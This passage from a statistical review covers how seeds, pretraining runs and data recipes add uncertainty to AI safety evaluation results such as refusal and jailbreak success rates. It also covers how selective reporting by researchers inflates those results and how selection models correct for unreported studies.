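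Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety data for one recipe. The gap between twins and other pairs stayed about the same, but two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on each set of safety data, correlated at only 0.558. Changing the safety data therefore altered the profile more than changing the pretraining run did, so the run matters most only when the safety data is fixed. The average non-refusal rate also fell from 49% to 25% with the new data, a far larger change than seeds or runs produced.

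### One interval, worked twice

Chang and colleagues' results give values for the terms that most studies cannot estimate. In percentage points of WildGuard's rate, the standard deviation is 2.1 for the post-training seed, 2.7 for the pretraining run and 3.5 for the data recipe. These can be added to Beyer and colleagues' example of 75 successes in 150 prompts. Counting prompts only, the standard error is

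$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{150}} = 0.041$$

or 4.1 points, and the interval is 42% to 58%. Adding the post-training seed and the pretraining run gives

$$\sqrt{4.1^2+2.1^2+2.7^2}\approx 5.3$$

points, and the interval becomes 40% to 60%. That is only about 30% wider, because with 150 prompts the choice of prompts is still the largest source of error.

Now suppose the team runs a bigger test, with 3,212 prompts and 20 responses to each, as Chang and colleagues did, and again finds a rate of 50%. In Chang and colleagues' main one-billion-parameter models, the variance from prompt to prompt was 0.122 with 20 responses, about half the 0.25 for single responses. The standard error from prompts and responses is then $\sqrt{0.122/3212}$, or 0.6 points. Including the seed and the run raises it to 3.5 points, more than five times as large.

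| Sources of chance counted | What the interval is about | 150 prompts, 1 response each | 3,212 prompts, 20 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | This checkpoint | 42.0–58.0% | 48.8–51.2% |
| Also the post-training seed | The safety training's average result on this base model | 41.0–59.0% | 45.7–54.3% |
| Also the pretraining run | Its average result on base models from the same data | 39.6–60.4% | 43.2–56.8% |
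| Also the data recipe | Its average result across data recipes like these 25 | 37.5–62.5% | 40.3–59.7% |

The standard deviations in the lower rows come from small models, so those rows are illustrations. Differences between data recipes also substitute for differences between model families, and they are probably too small, since real families also differ in architecture, size and post-training.

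Generating more responses to each prompt wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a single answer into prompt variance and sampling variance. For Chang and colleagues' main models, these are about 0.115 and 0.135, respectively. Unlimited responses to each prompt would eliminate the sampling variance but leave the 0.115 from the prompts.

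A team has to train more models to learn about a training method, and most of the processor time goes to pretraining base models. Each pretraining run that Chang and colleagues repeated took about 745 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 for post-training one model. By their estimates, the standard error is 2.93 points with one base model and four post-training seeds, and 2.43 points with two base models and one seed each, though the uncertainty ranges of these estimates overlap. The standard error fell below 2 points with three base models, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 12.

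### Which interval the reader needs

A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs only the first row of the table, because it will deploy that checkpoint and the results of other training runs won't affect its users. Researchers who claim that a training method makes models safer need the lower rows. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, similarly recommends that researchers treat the models they tested as a random sample when drawing conclusions about other models.

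Using the narrow interval for the broad claim can produce many false discoveries. For example, two teams might apply the same safety training to two base models from different runs of the same recipe, then test both on the same 150 prompts, with 20 responses to each. Because mostly the same prompts are hard for both models, a paired comparison is precise, with a standard error of about 1.9 points if the models resemble Chang and colleagues'. But the standard deviation of the true difference between two such models is about 4.9 points. If those differences follow a normal distribution, nearly half of all such pairs will differ significantly at the usual 5% level. With all 3,212 prompts, about 87% would. These differences between checkpoints would be real, but the training method wouldn't have caused them, since both models had the same one. A team that trains several seeds and reports the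 best is even more likely to find a false improvement.

Pooling studies only partly accounts for variation between training runs. If every study trains its own models from separate base models, a random-effects model includes the differences between seeds and runs as heterogeneity. But many jailbreak studies attack the same few released models. Ten studies of one Llama 2 checkpoint share its pretraining run and safety training, so pooling can't remove the errors from those sources, and the studies provide only one sample for a claim about models trained in the same way.

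## Forms of selective reporting and how much each inflates a result

Chance differences between prompts, seeds and training runs make a result uncertain, but they don't push it in any particular direction. Researchers can introduce a bias when they see several results and choose which ones to report. If a team trains ten models with the same method and publishes only the safest model's result, that result will usually overstate how safe the method makes models.

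### Six forms and their hard cases

| Form | What the researchers do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported study | Leave a whole study unpublished because of its result | A defence barely works, so the team drops the project |
| Best seed or variant | Run one method several times or in several configurations, and report the best | A paper describes the safest of ten training runs |
| Favourable model or dataset | Report only the models or prompt sets on which the method did well | An attack works on two of six models, and the paper covers those two |
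| Switched outcome | Change the main measure after seeing the results | The attack success rate hardly falls, so the paper leads with a harmfulness score |
| Weak baseline | Compare the method with a rival that a fair test would have made stronger | A new attack gets 50 attempts per prompt and the old one gets one |
| Hand-picked example | Show the clearest case as if it were typical | A paper shows the one network component whose role is easy to name |

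These count as selective reporting only if the results influenced the choice, which outsiders often can't tell.

Some studies go unreported for reasons unrelated to their results, such as when a company never publishes any of its defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, suggests that this may be common, because companies have little reason to publicise their protections. If these secret defences work better than the academic ones, the published average understates how well defences can work.

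Reporting only the best variant is harder to judge when the tuning is disclosed. Suppose a team tries 36 configurations of an attack, says so, and reports the best. If it used the same prompts to choose the configuration and to score it, part of the winner's lead is luck. If it scored the winner on fresh prompts, the result is a fair estimate for a tuned attack. Chang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they looked for the prompts on which each model failed most often. They chose the prompts using half of the model's responses and scored them using the other half. Disclosure doesn't remove the luck, but readers who see the disclosure can allow for it. Some readers may miss it. For example, according to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, the paper on an attack called CodeAttack reports three variants in the body but only the best one in the abstract.

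*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes papers that use only part of a standard collection, such as 48 of its 85 datasets, without explaining why. Readers can't tell whether the other 37 were set aside before running anything or dropped after the method did badly on them.

Switching outcomes can correct a mistake. For example, a team might replace its judge after discovering that it counts some refusals as successes. But if the team checks its judge only after disappointing results, it will fix the errors that lower its method's score and leave in place those that raise it.

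A team may use a weak baseline because it doesn't know of a stronger one. In that case it hasn't reported selectively, and even a complete run record (a list of everything it tried) wouldn't reveal the problem. The comparison is still unfair, so it needs the kind of correction that a bias model makes.

A single example can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. One successful jailbreak proves that a model can fail, however many attempts came before it. Selection can also be hard to spot. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how a researcher could train many models that predict about equally well, then present the one whose explanation supports the desired claim. The chosen model's accuracy would be genuine, so it would give readers no reason for suspicion.

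### The best of k runs

Suppose $k$ independent runs with different seeds all estimate the same quantity $\theta$, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is $\sigma$. Run $i$ then gives $\theta + \sigma z_i$, where $z_i$ is a standard normal draw. Reporting only the best run therefore inflates the result by $\sigma$ times the largest of the $k$ draws.

The chance that all $k$ draws fall below some value $z$ is $\Phi(z)^k$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, $k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Its mean is

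$$m(k) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

so the best run exceeds the truth by $\sigma\, m(k)$ on average. For one run $m(k)$ is 0, for two it is 0.56, for ten about 1.54 and for a hundred about 2.51. Most of the damage comes early, since the first ten runs add more than the next ninety.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this inflation as part of a study of 2,047 tabular datasets from general machine learning, not AI safety. Roth trained random forests, whose training involves randomness, with up to 100 seeds and compared the best AUC with the average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

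| Seeds tried | $m(k)$ | Measured excess in AUC | Implied $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.016 | 0.0104 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.021 | 0.0107 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.024 | 0.0107 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.026 | 0.0104 |

The formula has one unknown, $\sigma$, and all five rows give a value near 0.010. Logistic regression produces the same model whatever the seed, so its $\sigma$ is zero, and it showed no excess, as the formula predicts.

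This is good evidence for how the excess grows with $k$, but not for its typical size. In a separate experiment, Roth found an excess of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds, nearly three times as large. The median spread between seeds was 0.0027, so a minority of noisy datasets may account for much of the average. The excess for the best of ten seeds also shrank with more data, from 0.137 with 50 rows to 0.005 with 10,000.

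For safety training, Chang and colleagues' small models give a rough idea of $\sigma$. The standard deviation between their post-training seeds was 2.1 percentage points. On a test with 150 prompts and one response to each, randomness in the responses adds about 3.0 points, so

$$\sigma = \sqrt{2.1^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 3.66$$

The choice of prompts adds little variation between seeds, because every seed is tested on the same ones. The best of ten seeds will therefore look about 5.6 points safer than the average seed.

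Whether all of that is error depends on what one wants to estimate. For a company that deploys the chosen model, about 1.9 of the 5.6 points are real, because seeds differ and the one with the best score tends to be better than average. The other 3.8 or so come from lucky responses and would disappear in a retest. For a reader who wants to know what the training method usually achieves, all 5.6 points are excess.

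When a paper reports the number of runs ($k$) and the standard deviation across them ($\sigma$), readers can correct for the selection of the best run. If the best of ten seeds gave harmful responses to 44% of prompts and $\sigma$ is 4 percentage points, the estimate for an average seed is about 50%. The value of $k$ must include abandoned runs, and similar runs count for less than independent ones.

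Selection also makes results from different studies agree too closely. If every team reports the best of its ten runs, the reported results vary between teams by only 0.59$\sigma$, so a reviewer sees less disagreement than if every team had reported one run.

### Variants that really differ

Results from different seeds differ mostly by luck, but configurations of an attack often differ a lot in how well they work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* tested nine configurations of an attack called PAIR. On the model Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of prompts, and the average success rate was 39.7%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75% and 51.6%.

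The formula does reasonably well here. The nine rates for Mistral-7B have a standard deviation of 18 points and $m(9)$ is about 1.49, so the formula predicts an excess of 27 points, against an actual 29. It does worse on the paper's other experiment, which has 36 configurations, predicting 52 points against an actual 65. The formula assumes a normal distribution, but 20 of the 36 configurations succeeded on 2% of prompts or fewer, while six succeeded on about half or more. Readers need the full list of rates when the distribution is this lopsided.

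With 10,000 rows of data, the excess from choosing a lucky seed had nearly vanished, but Roth still found an excess of 0.039 from choosing the model configuration with the best test score. Roth attributes most of that to some algorithms being better than others, a difference that more data doesn't remove.

### Leaving out datasets and studies

Testing on many datasets does not prevent selective reporting if the researchers can leave some out. Suppose a method has no effect on average and its results vary across datasets with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the researchers report only the better half, the reported average will be about 0.80$\sigma$ above zero. Adding datasets shrinks the standard error but not this bias, so the false effect becomes more statistically significant.

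Choosing which datasets to report can reverse a result. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) compared two standard algorithms on 66 datasets, and gradient boosting beat logistic regression on average. When they kept only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, it came out significantly better (p = 0.0026). Correcting the p-value requires knowing how many datasets the researchers tried, and the correction is so strict that it also hides many real improvements. Detecting selection is easier, and they did so in 959 of 1,000 trials by comparing the reported five datasets with five drawn at random.

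Cherry-picking can also change rankings. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. Switching outcomes has a similar effect. In Roth's comparison of two algorithms on 100 datasets, the winner on 31 of the datasets depended on which of six standard measures was used.

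The figure of 0.80$\sigma$ also applies to unreported studies. In the invented example of studies A, B and C, the results vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in log odds, from chance and heterogeneity combined. If researchers published only the better half of many such studies, the published average would be almost 0.6 too high, which is about half the pooled estimate.

The number of unpublished studies is much harder to establish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 papers in a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Some of the gap may arise because researchers use the second format for riskier hypotheses.

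Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, say that registering studies in advance has not caught on in machine learning. They argue that researchers often abandon methods that don't beat the best existing ones, because such work is unlikely to be published. *Reproducibility* (2025) adds that negative results take time to write up and earn few citations. Both papers give plausible reasons why results would go unpublished, but neither counts how many do.

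### How outsiders have detected selection

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could privately test several unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. The site ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous responses. Singh and colleagues scraped about 5,800 of these head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and counted each company's unreleased models. Meta had 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google had 10.

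They couldn't see the private models' scores, so they tested the advantage themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. The site's confidence intervals imply a $\sigma$ of roughly 11 points, so the better of two copies should beat the other by about 12. With 27 identical copies, the best would score about 22 points above their average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but their figures of about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20 don't agree. The live test is better evidence, though it is small. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, as they acknowledge in the paper.

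In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed only published papers. These papers used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, which engineers normally solve with standard numerical methods. Of the 82 articles that compared the two approaches on speed or computation required, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning did better.

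McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether those 76 comparisons were fair. The two methods should have equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. The standard method should also be efficient for the problem. Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. When they repeated ten results with stronger baselines, the standard method won in seven of them. In one case, a 1,000-fold advantage shrank to 7-fold, and in another, a method reported as 24 times faster than the standard one was 10 times slower.

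To look for selective reporting of outcomes, McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles that claimed a win with 60 others that used a type of neural network known to be slower than standard methods. Relative speed or amount of computation appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the first group and 8% of the second, and only 12% of the second group mentioned either anywhere. There may be other reasons for leaving speed out of the second group, such as an interest in accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim accept that this is evidence of biased reporting, not proof, but a difference of 80% to 8% is hard to explain without such bias.

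### Attack papers and defence papers

Selective reporting nearly always favours machine learning in the fluid-flow papers, but it has no common direction in safety papers. A high attack success rate makes a paper that introduces an attack more impressive and a paper that introduces a defence less impressive.

Zhang argues that the two kinds of paper also face different standards. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Researchers who propose an attack can therefore look for a model on which it works, while researchers who propose a defence have a reason to avoid testing it against attacks that would break it.

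Suppose attack papers overstate success rates by 5.6 points and defence papers understate them by the same amount. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel in the average but increase the apparent heterogeneity. If there are twice as many attack papers, the average is about 1.9 points too high. The error is largest when a reviewer takes the rates without a defence from attack papers and those with a defence from defence papers. The two errors then add up, and a defence that lowers the rate by 20 points seems to lower it by 31.

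Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The ratio of attack papers to defence papers was 2.10 to 1 in security venues and 1.12 to 1 in AI venues. Defences may be harder to build, so these counts don't show that defence papers are missing. The counts also cover AI security in general, including image recognition and privacy.

In papers on both attacks and defences, selective reporting can inflate some numbers and deflate others. Researchers proposing a defence benefit from a high attack success rate before the defence is applied and a low one afterwards, while those proposing an attack benefit from a high success rate for their own attack and low rates for its rivals. The same attack may therefore look strong in the paper that introduces it and weak in later papers that use it as a baseline. The difference in treatment can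 be large. Huang and colleagues' comparison used 392 responses per prompt for the new attack and one for the old. A reviewer should therefore record what role each number played in its paper.

### Direct evidence from safety papers

The evidence that safety researchers have room to select results is much stronger than the evidence that they do it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* shows how much the choice of configuration can matter, but only for two attacks, three small models and 100 prompts. Its results come from its own experiments, so they don't show how other teams chose what to report. The CodeAttack paper does emphasise its best variant, but it publishes the other variants too.

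Larger surveys haven't filled the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety but didn't calculate a pooled effect, because the studies' threat models and judges differed too much. The usual statistical checks for missing studies also require results on a common scale, so they can't be used either.

Individual papers often lack the information needed for a correction. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, didn't repeat their full experiment to measure how much the results vary between runs. They say so and make no claims of statistical significance, but a reader still can't get $\sigma$ from their results.

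None of these papers compares what a safety team ran with what it published, as medical researchers can do using trial protocols. The closest substitute may be to compare the success rate an attack's inventors report with the rate other teams get for the same attack on the same model.

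## Selection models: estimating which results went unreported

Without records of what safety teams ran, a reviewer has only the reported results, but these contain some information about the missing ones. If researchers mostly drop results that aren't statistically significant, reported results will be common just above the significance threshold and scarce just below it. Small studies will also seem to find larger effects than big ones, because they need larger estimates to reach significance. A selection model uses these patterns to estimate how likely researchers were to report each kind of result, and what the average effect would have been if they had reported everything.

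### Building the likelihood

The selection model starts from the results that studies would give without any selection, which the random-effects model already describes. If study $i$ has standard error $s_i$, its estimate $y_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance $\tau^2 + s_i^2$. We write its density as $g_i(y)$.

The selection function, $w(z)$, gives each possible result's relative chance of being reported. Here $z = y/s_i$ is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the usual 5% level when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

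Results near a value $y$ arise with density $g_i(y)$, and researchers report a share of them proportional to $w(y/s_i)$. The density of reported results is therefore proportional to the product of the two. The product doesn't integrate to 1, because some results have dropped out, so we divide by its total:

$$f_i(y \mid \text{reported}) = \frac{w(y/s_i)\, g_i(y)}{A_i}, \qquad A_i = \int w(x/s_i)\, g_i(x)\, dx$$

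The denominator $A_i$ is the average chance of reporting for a study with that standard error. The likelihood is the product of $f_i$ over all the reported studies, and software searches for the values of $\theta$, $\tau^2$ and the selection function that maximize it.

The correction comes from the denominator, $A_i$. The selection function in the numerator doesn't involve $\theta$, so without $A_i$ the best-fitting $\theta$ would be the ordinary pooled estimate. If researchers favour significant positive results, a larger true effect means they report more results, so $A_i$ grows with $\theta$. Dividing by $A_i$ then penalises larger values of $\theta$ and lowers the estimate. If researchers report every result with the same probability, $w$ cancels and the model is an ordinary random-effects meta-analysis.

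Statisticians have tried many forms for $w$. As McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen (2016), in *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, recount, the first selection model, from 1984, assumed that only significant results appear. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, replaced this with a step function inside a random-effects model. The steps depend on the p-value, which in its one-tailed form is the chance of a result at least this far in the expected direction if the technique had no effect:

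$$w(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & p \le a_1 \\ w_2 & a_1 < p \le a_2 \\ \ \vdots & \\ w_k & a_{k-1} < p \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The reviewer chooses the cutpoints $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the model estimates the heights $w_2, \dots, w_k$. The model uses p-values because researchers, reviewers and editors tend to find significant results more conclusive. With steps, the integral also becomes a sum, $A_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$, where $B_{ij}$ is the normal probability that study $i$ lands in interval $j$.

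Vevea and Hedges (1995), in *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size*, extended the model to include covariates, as in meta-regression. They also used one-tailed p-values to distinguish significant results in the expected direction from those in the opposite direction, which researchers may be much less keen to publish.

### How a true effect of 0.20 becomes 0.33

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 studies, a weak jailbreak raises the log odds of a harmful response by 0.20, the same true effect in every study. Each study has a standard error of 0.15, which requires about 360 prompts with the attack and 360 without it when success rates are near 50%. Researchers report every result that is significant in the expected direction and one in ten of the rest.

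A result is significant if the estimate exceeds 1.96 × 0.15 = 0.294. This threshold is 0.094, or $c = 0.627$ standard errors, above the true effect. A standard normal draw exceeds $c$ with probability $1-\Phi(c) = 0.2654$, so 2,654 studies are significant and 7,346 are not.

A standard normal draw averages $\varphi(c)/(1-\Phi(c))$ if it lies above $c$ and $-\varphi(c)/\Phi(c)$ if it lies below. With $\varphi(c) = 0.3278$, the significant studies average 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.3278/0.2654 = 0.385, and the others average 0.20 − 0.15 × 0.3278/0.7346 = 0.133.

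| | Studies run | Average estimate | Studies reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 2,654 | 0.385 | 2,654 |
| Not significant | 7,346 | 0.133 | 735 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.200 | 3,389 |

The average of the reported results is

$$\frac{2654 \times 0.385 + 735 \times 0.133}{3389} \approx 0.33$$

or, as a formula with $q$ for the relative chance of reporting a non-significant result,

$$\text{mean reported effect} = \theta + s\,\frac{(1-q)\,\varphi(c)}{q + (1-q)(1-\Phi(c))}, \qquad c = 1.96 - \frac{\theta}{s}$$

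An ordinary meta-analysis of 100 of these reported studies would typically estimate 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.36, which is far from the true value.

Estimates from real research are similar to the exaggeration of about 65% that this simple filter produces. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses*, adjusted over 68,000 meta-analyses for selective reporting. The unadjusted averages were 1.39 times the adjusted ones in psychology, 1.62 times in medicine and 2.16 times in economics. The accuracy of these factors depends on the assumptions behind the statistical corrections.

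### Getting back to 0.20

The reviewer now has the 3,389 reported results and knows neither $\theta$ nor $q$. With $n$ reported results, of which $n_0$ are not significant, the log-likelihood (leaving out constants) is

$$\ell(\theta, q) = -\sum_i \frac{(y_i-\theta)^2}{2s^2} + n_0 \ln q - n \ln A, \qquad A = q + (1-q)(1-\Phi(c))$$

At its maximum, the derivatives with respect to $\theta$ and $q$ are both zero, which gives two conditions. The model's predicted average effect for reported results must equal the observed average, 0.33, and its predicted share of significant results must equal the observed share, 2,654/3,389 = 78%.

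Many combinations of $\theta$ and $q$ satisfy the first condition:

| Relative chance of reporting a non-significant result ($q$) | True effect that gives a reported average of 0.33 | Predicted share of significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.33 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 87% |

Only the row with $q = 0.1$ matches the observed share of significant results, so the model estimates a true effect of 0.20. If the true effect were 0.33 and researchers reported everything, 40% of the reported results would fail to reach significance, but only 22% do.

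This works well because the example has no heterogeneity, so the results before selection have a known shape. When true effects vary in an unknown way, an odd distribution of reported results could come from the filter or from the effects. A sharp jump at the significance threshold would still be evidence of the filter, because chance error smooths out any jump in the true effects, but a filter that gradually favours larger results leaves no such jump.

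### Comparing precise and imprecise studies

Having studies with different standard errors helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose the same filter applies to three groups of studies, all with a true effect of 0.20:

| Standard error | Average reported effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 |

Nearly all the precise studies reach significance, so the filter barely affects them. Without a filter, the averages would all be 0.20, and the only difference would be that the imprecise studies' results were more spread out.

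Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, prove that comparing results with the same $z$ but different standard errors can reveal the selection function. Such results are equally likely to be reported, so the effect of selection cancels. The proof doesn't assume a particular shape for the selection function or for the distribution of true effects.

For example, in the group with a standard error of 0.15, reported results near $z = 2$ (significant) outnumber those near $z = 1$ (not significant) by 8.46 to 1. In the group with a standard error of 0.30, the ratio is 4.35 to 1. The filter has multiplied both ratios by ten, so dividing the second by the first cancels its effect and gives 0.514. For normal estimates of a single true effect, the logarithm of this quotient is $\theta(1/0.30 - 1/0.15)$, or $-3.33\,\theta$. Since ln 0.514 = −0.67, $\theta$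 is 0.20.

With a true effect of 0.20 and no selective reporting, the first group would have 0.846 results near $z = 2$ for every one near $z = 1$. The observed ratio is ten times as high, so the selection function must make a significant result ten times as likely to be reported as a nonsignificant one.

If true effects vary, with a distribution $\mu$, the same comparison for standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

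$$\frac{f(z \mid s_2)}{f(z \mid s_1)} = C \cdot \frac{\int \varphi(z - \theta/s_2)\, d\mu(\theta)}{\int \varphi(z - \theta/s_1)\, d\mu(\theta)}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $z$. The selection function has disappeared from the right-hand side, so in principle a reviewer with enough studies can work out $\mu$ first and then find the filter. Andrews and Kasy's proof requires standard errors that vary continuously over some range. In practice their datasets are too small for such a flexible analysis, so they fit step functions much like those of Hedges.

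The proof also assumes that true effects are independent of precision. If researchers run small studies when they expect a large effect, small studies will show larger effects even if they report every result. The model would then correct for selective reporting that didn't happen.

The other main assumption is that the chance of reporting depends only on the result, through $z$. An earlier draft, Andrews and Kasy's *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017), shows that a general preference for large studies causes no problem if it raises the chances of all their results in the same proportion. Always reporting the more significant of two experiments breaks this assumption, because whether the first result appears then depends on the second as well as on its own $z$, and the second depends on the true effect.

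### An application to minimum wages

In one application, Andrews and Kasy used 1,000 estimates from 37 US studies of whether minimum wages reduce employment. The plain average of these estimates implies that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by about 0.41%.

They divided the results into four intervals by the direction of the effect and whether it was significant. Non-significant results were about 30% as likely to be reported as significant job losses (27% if they pointed towards job gains and 32% if towards losses). After correction, the average effect of a 10% rise was a 0.18% fall in employment, less than half the original figure. This was still significantly different from zero, but only just, with a standard error of 0.09 points.

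The model also estimated that significant job gains were 70% as likely to be reported as significant job losses, but this figure depends heavily on the assumptions used. It dropped to 23% when Andrews and Kasy assumed that true effects follow a normal distribution instead of one with heavier tails. A method that makes no assumption about the distribution gave 117%, meaning that researchers slightly favoured job gains. The figure may vary so much partly because 1,000 estimates from 37 studies contain much less information than 1,000 separate studies would.

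The minimum-wage studies have no replications to check the estimated filter against. But other teams had repeated 18 economics experiments, so Andrews and Kasy could use two methods to estimate the chance of reporting a non-significant result relative to a significant one. They got 2.9% using the replications and 3.8% using only the original papers.

Once a reviewer has estimated the filter, they can also correct a single paper's result. Andrews and Kasy look for the true effect that would make the paper's result the median of reported results. With the tenfold filter from the jailbreak example, a study reporting 0.33 with a standard error of 0.15 has a corrected estimate of about 0.17. A study reporting 0.75 with the same standard error needs almost no correction, because with an effect that far above the threshold, the study would probably have been significant anyway.

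### Relative chances and missing studies

All these reporting probabilities are relative. In the jailbreak example, researchers reported all the significant results and 10% of the others. If they had reported half of the significant results and 5% of the others, 20,000 studies would have produced the same 3,389 reported results with the same distribution, so no analysis of the reported results could tell the two situations apart.

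The correction gives 0.20 in both cases, so it doesn't require telling them apart. But without telling them apart, a reviewer can estimate only the minimum number of unreported studies, because the chance of reporting a significant result can't be more than 100%. In the example, at least 6,611 studies are missing. To get the actual number, a reviewer would need outside information, such as a register of every study that researchers started. The model also can't show whether authors or journals filtered the results.

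The minimum number of unfavorable results that a fitted model implies is a useful check on whether the model is believable. In a worked example from a 2020 talk, the statistician Wolfgang Viechtbauer fits a step function to ten studies. Three were significant in the expected direction, six were not significant, and one was significant in the opposite direction. The estimated relative chance of reporting a non-significant result was 0.028, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.087. Taken literally, that estimate and the six reported non-significant results imply that at least 214 studies had non-significant results. Even the upper end of the interval implies at least 69. A reviewer who knows the field can judge whether researchers could have run that many.

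### How many studies a selection model needs

Estimating the filter along with the effect makes the estimate of the effect less precise. In the jailbreak example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about $0.27/\sqrt{n}$ under the usual large-sample approximation, where $n$ is the number of reported studies. A plain average has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{n}$, so the corrected estimate needs more than three times as many studies to be equally precise.

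| Reported studies | 95% interval for the true effect (0.20) | 95% interval for $q$ (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.21 |

With 20 studies, a reviewer could learn that some selection had probably occurred, but not whether it was mild or severe. These intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated assuming no heterogeneity and a chance of being reported that changes exactly at the significance threshold.

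Many meta-analyses are smaller than this. In the collection that Bartoš and colleagues examined, the median number of studies per meta-analysis was 5 in medicine, 18 in psychology and 66 in economics. In their 2017 draft, Andrews and Kasy analyzed 22 estimates of how deworming affects children's weight. They estimated that non-significant results were 2.5 times as likely to be included as significant ones, but the standard error was 1.9, so the data are consistent with selection in either direction or none.

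For small collections of studies, Vevea and Woods (2005), in *Publication Bias in Research Synthesis*, propose choosing the selection function in advance instead of estimating it. The reviewer tries several plausible functions, from mild to severe, and sees how the corrected effect changes. The table of $q$ values above can be used this way. A reviewer with only a handful of jailbreak studies averaging 0.33 couldn't tell which row applies, but could say that the true effect would still be about 0.12 if researchers reported only one in fifty non-significant results.

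### Performance in simulations

Researchers can test a correction by simulating studies with a known true effect, hiding some of the results, and checking whether the correction recovers that effect. McShane and colleagues did this for collections of 20 to 100 reported studies, measuring effects in standard deviations. In their more realistic tests, results that were significant in the expected direction were four or ten times as likely to be reported as other results.

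One study compared step-function models with two newer methods, p-curve and p-uniform, which use only the significant results and assume that all studies share one true effect. When the newer methods' assumptions held, all the methods did well. When true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that they accounted for about half the variation between studies, p-curve and p-uniform overestimated the average effect, especially when it was small. Studies with larger true effects are more likely to reach significance, so they are overrepresented in the results that p-curve and p-uniform use, and neither method corrects for this.

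A step-function model that also estimated $\tau^2$ did much better, although its confidence intervals were sometimes still somewhat too narrow, mainly with few studies and large effects. The results were similar with a standard deviation of 0.4, where about three quarters of the variation was real, except that p-curve and p-uniform did even worse. McShane and colleagues therefore recommend using at least three parameters, for the average effect, the heterogeneity and the relative chance of reporting a non-significant result.

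A selection model that allows for heterogeneity may still give biased estimates if it assumes the wrong distribution of true effects. Replication Index's *Modeling Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses*, a blog post corrected in July 2026, describes simulations in which some studies had no true effect and the rest had normally distributed effects. The step-function model gave biased estimates, while the other methods compared did not. A safety technique that works in some settings and does nothing in others would produce a mixture like this.

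Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) compared a wider range of methods on simulated psychology studies, varying the heterogeneity, selective reporting and p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant). No method did best in every condition. According to R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, a post about these simulations, when there was publication bias, ordinary random-effects meta-analysis, which doesn't correct for it, found nonexistent effects nearly 100% of the time. Without publication bias, it performed better than any of the corrections, even with some p-hacking.

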